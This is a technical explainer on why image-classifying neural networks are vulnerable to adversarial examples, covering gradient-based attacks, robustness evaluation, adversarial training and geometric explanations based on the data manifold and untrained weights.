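# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: sparse training data, off-manifold inputs and the limits of confidence

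## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it, without changing its true class. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern of pixel changes to each. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their published figure "ostrich". The researchers had chosen the pictures at random, and each altered picture looked the same as the original to the eye.

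The result was surprising because these networks did well on pictures they had never seen, and most researchers assumed that a network that recognises a bus would still recognise it after an imperceptible change to the picture. Szegedy and colleagues found such changes that caused misclassification for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

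A second group found much the same thing in computer security, where people who write spam and malware have always tried to slip past filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. Both were easy to evade. In their account, a sensible attacker aims for an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because the defender could catch one that only just crosses the line between "malicious" and "legitimate" by moving the line a little.

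### Classifiers, confidence and the size of a change

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier the input is a row of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 dataset, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually rescale the values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. From these numbers the network computes a score $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

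$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 5, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of about 0.94. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence is calculated from the scores alone, so a confidence of 0.94 does not guarantee that the network is right 94% of the time. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the chosen class changes.

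To call a change "slight", we need a way to measure it. A perturbation of the small picture is a list of 3,072 differences, and the two most common measures in the literature, called norms, are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single difference. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm.

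The public benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps each. Changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. The benchmark's separate L2 budget is 0.5, or a little over two brightness steps per number if spread evenly. The field settled on such values because changes of that size should not alter the true class. With a much larger budget, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows, an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

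### How an attack finds the perturbation

The main tool for attacking a network is the gradient of the loss function, which is also used in training. The loss function measures how wrong the network is on one example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. In training, these numbers are the network's weights, and the training algorithm changes them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

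Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, which took a slow numerical optimisation for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

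Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. The attack needs one gradient computation. An ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store, was enough against GoogLeNet, another image network. In that demonstration, GoogLeNet labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

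FGSM is quick but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that its inventors built it for speed and not to find the closest adversarial example. The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and after a full step of size ε it may be out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

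$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point within the budget. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few pictures. The runs ended at many points that were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but their losses were very similar. So a picture can have many adversarial examples around it, and gradient methods seem to find about equally good ones wherever they start.

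In its taxonomy, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls altering the inputs to a finished model an evasion attack. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and NIST classes it as a form of white-box attack. The 2025 edition is the latest final version. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which act through software tools.

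### Measuring robustness and training for it

Ideally, a network's robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and in practice nobody can do it for a network of useful size. Researchers instead report the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which a better attack can only lower. One network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

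A weak attack can make a bad defence look strong, sometimes only because of rounding. When a network's confidence in the correct class is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model in which this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

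Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, trying each only on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, with drops of more than 10% for thirteen models. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness, zero gradients or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Measuring the robustness of those defences reliably requires an adaptive attack.

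The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training picture, the inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. These two steps repeat throughout training, so each attack targets the latest version of the network.

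Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with FGSM on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size still erred on 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the budget is large, a network trained on FGSM examples learns the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and has no defence against PGD. Training against PGD gave them the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Later models have done considerably better under attack, though *VanillaBench* still finds a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

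### The data manifold

Filling in the 3,072 numbers at random produces static, and someone could do it for a lifetime without getting a picture of a cat. Natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space, and there are comparatively few ways to change any one of them into another natural picture, such as turning the cat's head, dimming the light or shifting the camera. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) describes the general form of this idea, the manifold hypothesis, which says that such data lie on unknown low-dimensional surfaces inside the much larger input space. The data manifold is the thin region on or near which natural inputs lie.

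The data manifold is like a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room. A point that moves along the sheet stays on-manifold, and one that leaves the sheet goes off-manifold. The codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions, which is one for the sheet.

For images it is far larger, though estimates vary. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a data point grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Their estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, whose pictures have 784 pixels; 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10; and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 150,528 numbers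 per picture. When they tested the method on artificial pictures with at most ten degrees of freedom, they got estimates around ten.

That check is weak evidence about higher dimensions, and the estimates are probably too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work that found the neighbour-counting method severely underestimates the dimension. It also gives estimates from diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise) of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9. Even with 152 dimensions, a picture of a 9 has 632 independent directions that lead off the manifold. By Pope and colleagues' upper estimate, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,046.

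"Off-manifold" can describe two different kinds of input. A picture of static, or a chest X-ray sent to a classifier of animals, is far from all the training data. An adversarial example made from a photograph of a cat is at most 1.74 units from that photograph under the usual budget. Suppose the nearest training picture is 10 units from the original photograph. A step of 1.74 at right angles to the line between them increases that distance only to √(10² + 1.74²), or about 10.15. A rule that rejects inputs far from the training data would therefore reject the static but accept the adversarial example. Likewise, an explanation of why networks fail on static does not necessarily explain why they fail on a slightly altered photograph.

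Biggio and colleagues had already met the first situation when their attack sometimes moved a malicious sample into a region with almost no data. Little had constrained the classifier's output there, and the attack could succeed or fail. They added a term that steered the search back towards known legitimate samples. Researchers disagree about whether the small perturbations used in image attacks leave the manifold at all.

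### The facts to explain

Adversarial examples exist for nearly every network trained without a special defence. Szegedy and colleagues found them for deep networks and simple linear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues found them for support vector machines. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows theoretically that most convolutional networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input. An explanation therefore cannot depend on a peculiarity of one architecture.

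The perturbations are tiny, and their direction matters much more than their size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. When they raised the noise to 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still got about half of them right.

The perturbation usually looks like noise to a person. The pattern that makes a network label a bus an "ostrich" looks nothing like a bird. But *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks for the same picture and found recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. So some of the apparent noise is specific to each network and hides a pattern the networks share.

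Adversarial examples also carry over between separately trained models, a property known as transfer. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists transfer as an established fact that holds across architectures and even training datasets. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single patterns that cause errors on most natural images and in several networks. Transfer is often partial. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one small network caused errors in a similar one 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% in the reverse direction. Larger random noise caused no errors, so the weaknesses cannot be merely accidents of one training run.

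The wrong answers often come with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack networks they had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of the images and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Adversarial training made the MNIST errors rarer, but the average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

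Finally, adversarial examples rarely mislead people. This is partly because researchers choose the perturbation budget so that the true class doesn't change, and much of the evidence is their own inspection of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people have no difficulty reading MNIST digits at a large budget of 0.25. But the limit of what people can tolerate is not far off. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST digits with an L2 perturbation of 4.5 and concede that these could confuse a person too.

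## The view that networks fail where there is no training data

Training directly constrains a network's answers only at the training examples. A test set does not show how the network behaves off the data manifold, because test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and lie on or near that manifold. Two networks that give the same answers on the manifold and different answers off it have the same test accuracy, even if one has its decision boundary halfway between the classes and the other has a boundary that passes very close to every picture. Nearly all of input space is off the manifold, so a boundary can be misplaced in many ways without lowering test accuracy.

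Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish the boundary people use to sort pictures from the boundary a network learns. With enough training examples, the two stay close together where there is data. Elsewhere the network's boundary is only an extrapolation, so a small step off the manifold can cross it without crossing the human one. This produces an adversarial example.

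This view would explain how a network can be both accurate and fragile. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since natural pictures don't change in ways that take them off the manifold. Some evidence suggests that scarce data matter. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several studies that found adversarial examples mostly in low-density regions of the training data, and one in which even adversarially trained models failed when the attack started from such regions. However, these regions contain some training data, whereas the view concerns regions with none.

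### Low-probability pockets

Szegedy and colleagues proposed the first version of this idea when they discovered adversarial examples. They suggested that the examples form low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit. They compared them to the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains rational numbers, yet a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational.

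*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the analogy into a classifier that is supposed to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number wrongly. It makes no mistakes on a random test set, but every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. It is therefore logically possible for a classifier to have perfect test accuracy and still be vulnerable everywhere.

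Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why a network would learn such pockets, and suggested only that the high non-linearity of deep networks makes them possible. Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, even though their boundary is flat and has no room for pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for the pockets directly. They moved a picture of a 4 step by step along the direction given by FGSM and recorded the network's ten class scores at each step. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad continuous regions and that correct answers occur only on a thin manifold around the data. That finding rules out finely scattered pockets but agrees with the rest of the view.

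### A boundary that lies almost along the data

Tanay and Griffin offered a simpler explanation than the pockets, in which the boundary between classes is tilted so that it lies close to the data. In a two-dimensional example, class A lies on a horizontal line between one and three units left of the centre, and class B lies on the same line between one and three units right of it. A vertical boundary through the centre separates the classes and is at least one unit from every point. Rotating the boundary about the centre until it is five degrees from horizontal still leaves A on one side and B on the other, but the innermost point of B is now only 0.09 units from the boundary. A tiny vertical step takes that point across, while a sideways step would still have to cover the full unit. Because the data never vary vertically, both boundaries classify every training and test example correctly.

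In this drawing, a point at horizontal position $x$ gets the score $x\cos\theta$ when the boundary is tilted by an angle θ from the vertical. Tilting multiplies every score by the same positive factor. The scores shrink, but none of them changes sign. Real data usually have a little spread in the tilting direction, and Tanay and Griffin calculated its effect for normally distributed data centred on the boundary. When the tilt goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the share of points that change class is

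$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

where $v_z$ is the variance in the direction of the tilt and $v_\perp$ the variance in the direction that the untilted boundary uses to separate the classes. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class of only 0.2% of the points. The tilted boundary also fits the finding that random noise is fairly harmless. On paper, a random step would often cross it, but in thousands of dimensions a random step rarely points at it.

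Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, using seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They then compared each learned boundary with the one halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle between the two was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest penalty and 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Under weak regularisation, the adversarial perturbations became faint and noisy, like those that mislead deep networks. Tanay writes in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that most of a linear classifier's capacity is its ability to tilt, and that it can use directions in which the data barely vary to separate training examples it otherwise could not.

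The most extreme case came from PCA whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which magnifies directions that had almost none. After whitening, the support vector machine had a test error of just 1.5%, but a perturbation on the order of $10^{-18}$ was enough to change its output.

This analysis covers only flat boundaries, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), a later geometric account, also points out. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that deep networks have a curved equivalent of the tilt, and admitted that nobody knew how to regularise those networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along directions of low variance.

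### The data sparsity hypothesis

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, stated the view most explicitly and tried to test it. They attributed the vulnerability to large regions of input space that contain no training data and to networks' many redundant parameters, which allow them to fit the same data with many different boundaries. These boundaries may be equally accurate but differ greatly in robustness. They proposed that the ideal boundary stays as far as possible from every class, with the network's output changing gradually from one class to another.

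To push networks towards such a boundary, they put artificial points into the empty regions. They measured the average distance between pairs of training images and used it to set the size of Gaussian noise, which changes every input value by a random amount. Adding this noise to a training image gave an unlabelled point, and the main experiments used one such point per image. For every point, labelled or not, they then made a close neighbour with noise ten times smaller, and trained the network on the loss

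$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \text{cross-entropy} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{all points}} \frac{\lVert f(\psi')-f(\psi)\rVert}{\lVert \psi'-\psi\rVert}$$

where $f$ gives the network's output probabilities, $\psi'$ is the neighbour of the point $\psi$, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises outputs that change quickly between a point and its neighbour. The unlabelled points have no correct class, so all the network has to learn there is to change its answer slowly.

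The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which estimates the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The percentages under attack include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are higher than robust accuracy in the usual sense. The perturbation budgets also differ from RobustBench's, so the results can be safely compared only with others in the table.

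| Dataset and training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.3% | 41.4% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 89.5% | 43.8% |
| MNIST, unlabelled points | 98.7% | 62.6% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, both | 98.8% | 93.6% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.2% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 89.5% | 80.1% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled points | 84.0% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
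| CIFAR-10, both | 83.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 87.2% | 6.5% | 0.01% |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 83.1% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Imagenette, unlabelled points | 84.9% | 12.7% | 0.55% |
| Imagenette, both | 82.4% | 69.6% | 67.7% |

The CIFAR-10 result of 43.6% accuracy under PGD is compared with a weak baseline, an adversarially trained network that scored 2.3%. That network reached 80.1% under FGSM but failed under PGD, as Mądry and colleagues had described for networks trained on FGSM examples. On Imagenette, where adversarial training worked, it reached 67.2%, while the method using unlabelled points alone reached 0.55%. Combining the two methods gained half a percentage point, about as much as the reported margin of error.

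The gains also probably did not come from filling empty space. When Paknezhad and colleagues varied the noise from 0.1 to 3 times its original size, the results under FGSM and PGD hardly changed, and they could not explain why. If a network failed because particular regions held no examples, the location of the new points should matter. The penalty on fast-changing outputs is a more likely cause. A stronger penalty of the same kind, which limits the network's sensitivity in every input direction, beat the original method on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette without any unlabelled points.

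The best evidence for the hypothesis is that robustness improved again when Paknezhad and colleagues added unlabelled points to this stronger penalty. The gain was small on colour images, where the average DeepFool perturbation grew from 3.56% to 3.98% of an image's own length on CIFAR-10, and from 2.57% to 2.73% on Imagenette. On MNIST it grew from 5.6 to 10.8 *times* the image's length, which cannot be the true distance to the boundary. Replacing a digit with a different digit takes a perturbation of about twice the image's length at most, so DeepFool must have missed much closer points on the boundary. Smoothing a network can make gradient attacks fail in this way, and Paknezhad and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. Their experiment gives fair support to the idea that smoother networks are harder to attack, but rather little to the idea that ordinary networks are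 easy to attack because of missing data.

### How many examples it would take to fill the gap

One noisy point per image is very few for a space of 3,072 dimensions. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how many points a robust classifier would need. They treat each class as a manifold of $k$ dimensions in an input space of $d$ dimensions, so the codimension is $d-k$. An attacker may start from any point on the manifold and move up to ε in any direction. A robust classifier must therefore be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and the tube has all $d$ dimensions even if the manifold has only two. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a boundary midway between them classifies every point in the tubes correctly, but it is still unclear whether a classifier can learn such a boundary from a realistic number of examples.

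Khoury and Hadfield-Menell idealise adversarial training as guaranteeing the right answer within a ball of radius ε around each training example and nowhere else. If a point lies at height $h$ above a flat manifold, and a training example lies at distance $s$ from the spot directly below the point, the ball around the example contains the point only if $s^2+h^2\le\varepsilon^2$. When the codimension is high, nearly all of the volume within ε of the manifold is where $h$ is almost ε. There, $s$ must be almost zero, so each example protects little more than the space directly above itself.

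For a flat manifold with sides of length $L$ and balls of radius 1, the number of examples needed to cover the tube is at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}{\pi^{k/2}\;\Gamma\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}\,L^k \;\approx\; \left(\frac{d-k}{2\pi}\right)^{k/2} L^k$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Covering the manifold itself is much cheaper, because the number of examples depends on $k$ and not on $d$. A two-dimensional square with sides of 20 needs a grid of 225 examples, whatever space contains it. To cover its tube in 500 dimensions takes at least 31,800. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and Pope and colleagues' upper estimate of 26 for the manifold, even a flat patch with sides of length 1 would need about $10^{35}$. This is how Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain that deep learning does so well on natural inputs and so badly next to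 them.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, needs far fewer examples because the closest one only has to belong to the right class, not lie within ε of the input. When an input moves straight off a flat manifold, its distances to the training examples of its own class all grow, but their order stays the same. The region in which a given example is the closest one (its Voronoi cell) is therefore long and thin, and extends away from the manifold in the directions where the balls do not reach far enough. For two parallel flat classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ball method needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as nearest neighbours for the same robustness. For $k = 26$ dimensions, that is a factor of 8,192.

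They tested the argument on artificial data. When they placed two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension, ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the resulting adversarial examples correctly. When they used two parallel planes instead, adversarial training with 6,498 examples still gave a less robust classifier than nearest neighbours with 450. Haldar and colleagues later proved that, for trained two-layer networks, the perturbation needed to change the answer also shrinks as the codimension grows.

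Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that most perturbations on the circles were within ten degrees of a direction leading straight off the manifold (88% in codimension 1 and 93% in codimension 500). Only the 88% figure is informative, because with codimension 500, more than 99.9% of random directions in the 501-dimensional space would also be that close.

On real data the advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared it on MNIST with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, nearest neighbours classified 78% of the altered digits correctly and the network none, but the attack had targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled it as well, but did not fool the network. Some of nearest neighbours' errors in this second test were understandable, because the altered digits had begun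 to look like the wrong class. Most people would read one of them as an 8, while the network classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence.

The enormous sample sizes also depend on the assumption that a network may do anything outside the balls. But Mądry and colleagues' network still classified nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack, so some robustness must carry over from the training pictures to new ones. The follow-up paper *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaces the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells, and reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

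### Why would training choose a bad boundary?

Missing data alone cannot make a classifier fragile, because a boundary in empty space can pass close to the data or stay far away. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets no examples off the manifold either, and it put its boundary in a good place on the artificial data. Redundant parameters do not explain the fragility, since they too only widen the choice of boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a robust function. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn one, but that is no reason to expect it to learn a fragile one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises a separate objection, that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.

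This view also has trouble explaining why adversarial examples made for one model can fool another. If nothing determined the decision boundary away from the training data, separately trained models should put it in different places, so something must push them towards similar mistakes. In one experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

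Tanay and Griffin offer overfitting as a cause, but their MNIST experiment shows a limit to that explanation. Their support vector machines tilted into directions in which the digits varied a little, but never into directions in which the digits did not vary at all, because overfitting requires some variation. This happened even though the data constrain a boundary least in the directions without variation. If deep networks are sensitive in those directions, the cause has to be in how they are built and trained.

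## Why training leaves networks sensitive in directions the data do not vary

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only when that weight affects the loss on some training example. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black (zero), so a weight that multiplies only a corner pixel never affects the loss and keeps its random initial value. This does no harm on ordinary digits, but when an attacker brightens the corner, the random weight can affect the network's output.

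### A linear example

Take a linear classifier that sorts inputs of CIFAR-10 size into two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose the inputs vary in only 20 of their 3,072 coordinates and are zero in all the others. With $y$ as the correct label (+1 or −1), the gradient of the loss for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = L'\big(y f(x)\big)\, y\, x_j$$

which is zero whenever $x_j$ is zero. The weights on the other 3,052 coordinates therefore never move. A common way to start training is to draw every weight at random with variance 1/3072, which gives the weight vector a total length of about 1. The 3,052 leftover weights make up nearly all of that length (0.997).

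Suppose the trained classifier gives some input an output of 1. An attacker who moves the input along the leftover weights lowers the output by 0.997 per unit of distance, so a step of length 1 brings it almost to 0. This step changes the 3,052 coordinates by a root-mean-square of about 0.018, or 4.6/255. An attacker who changes each of those coordinates by the same amount needs about 5.8/255, which is within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 would lower the output by only about half.

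An attacker who stays on the manifold has to move much further. If the two classes are 10 units apart within the 20 coordinates, learned weights of length 0.2 are enough to give them outputs of +1 and −1, and the attacker has to travel 5 units to reach the boundary. The boundary then lies at only about 11 degrees to the data. The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines never tilted into directions in which the data did not vary at all, but those machines have no random initial weights, and their training penalises useless weights. Here the tilt comes from the random initial weights, and training never removes it.

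One easy remedy is to divide the starting weights by 100. The necessary off-manifold step is then 100 units long, which is more than the greatest possible distance between two inputs with values between 0 and 1 (√3072, or about 55 units). The other remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. After $T$ steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the leftover weights have been multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 46,000 steps reduce them to a tenth. The 20 useful weights decay too, but the loss gradient keeps restoring them.

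Adding noise to every coordinate of the training data should also help, because it gives the leftover weights a gradient. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) studies how noisy training data can stabilise a network in this situation. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on noisy digits, the networks gained almost no protection against FGSM, which suggests that leftover weights were not their main weakness.

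### Two-layer networks on a flat manifold

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. A neuron is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The inputs have $d$ coordinates and lie exactly on a flat manifold through the origin, with codimension ℓ. The weights $w_i$ start at random with variance 1/d per coordinate, and gradient descent trains only these. Each output weight $u_i$ stays fixed at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The theorem assumes nothing about the number of training examples or their arrangement on the manifold, and it covers test inputs as well as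 training inputs.

The first result concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If $a$ neurons are active, the off-manifold part of this gradient almost certainly has a length of at least $\sqrt{a\ell/(2md)}$. For the dimensions of the linear example and half the neurons active, that is about 0.5. A steep gradient does not guarantee that the label will flip, since neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a particular off-manifold perturbation $z$ that flips it with high probability, and showed that

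$$\lVert z\rVert \;\le\; 8\sqrt{2}\;\lvert N(x)\rvert\;\frac{m}{a_{\text{opp}}}\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where $a_{\text{opp}}$ is the number of active neurons that push against the current answer.

The proof begins by rotating the space so that the data occupy only the first $d-\ell$ coordinates. This loses no generality because rotation does not change the distribution of the random initial weights. The last $\ell$ coordinates of every $w_i$ receive no gradient, so they keep their random initial values. For an input with a positive output, the adversarial perturbation is the sum of these untrained parts over all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum over all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron responds mainly to its own part of the perturbation. When $\ell$ is large enough compared with $m$, the perturbation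 lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every neuron with a negative one. This cannot increase the positive contributions to the output, and it makes the contributions of the active negative neurons more negative, so a long enough step changes the output's sign.

The guarantee is very loose at realistic sizes. The proof requires ℓ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which Melamed and colleagues describe as a technical limitation. With 3,072 inputs and a codimension of 3,052, this condition allows at most eight hidden neurons. If two of the eight are active and opposed to the current answer, the bound for an output of 1 is about 45 units, while the greatest possible distance between two pictures is about 55. The theorem is more informative about how the necessary perturbation grows with dimension. If ℓ is a fixed share of $d$, and the opposing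 active neurons are a fixed share of $m$, the perturbation grows only with the output. The length of a typical input grows with √d, and the output grows far more slowly because the training signal almost disappears once the network classifies every example confidently.

The direction of $z$ is the same for every input apart from its sign, so it is a universal perturbation for that network. But this direction depends on the network's random starting weights, and two networks with independent starts have nearly perpendicular leftover weights. In the linear example, a step of length 1 that cancels one classifier's output typically changes another's by only about 0.018. Leftover weights therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

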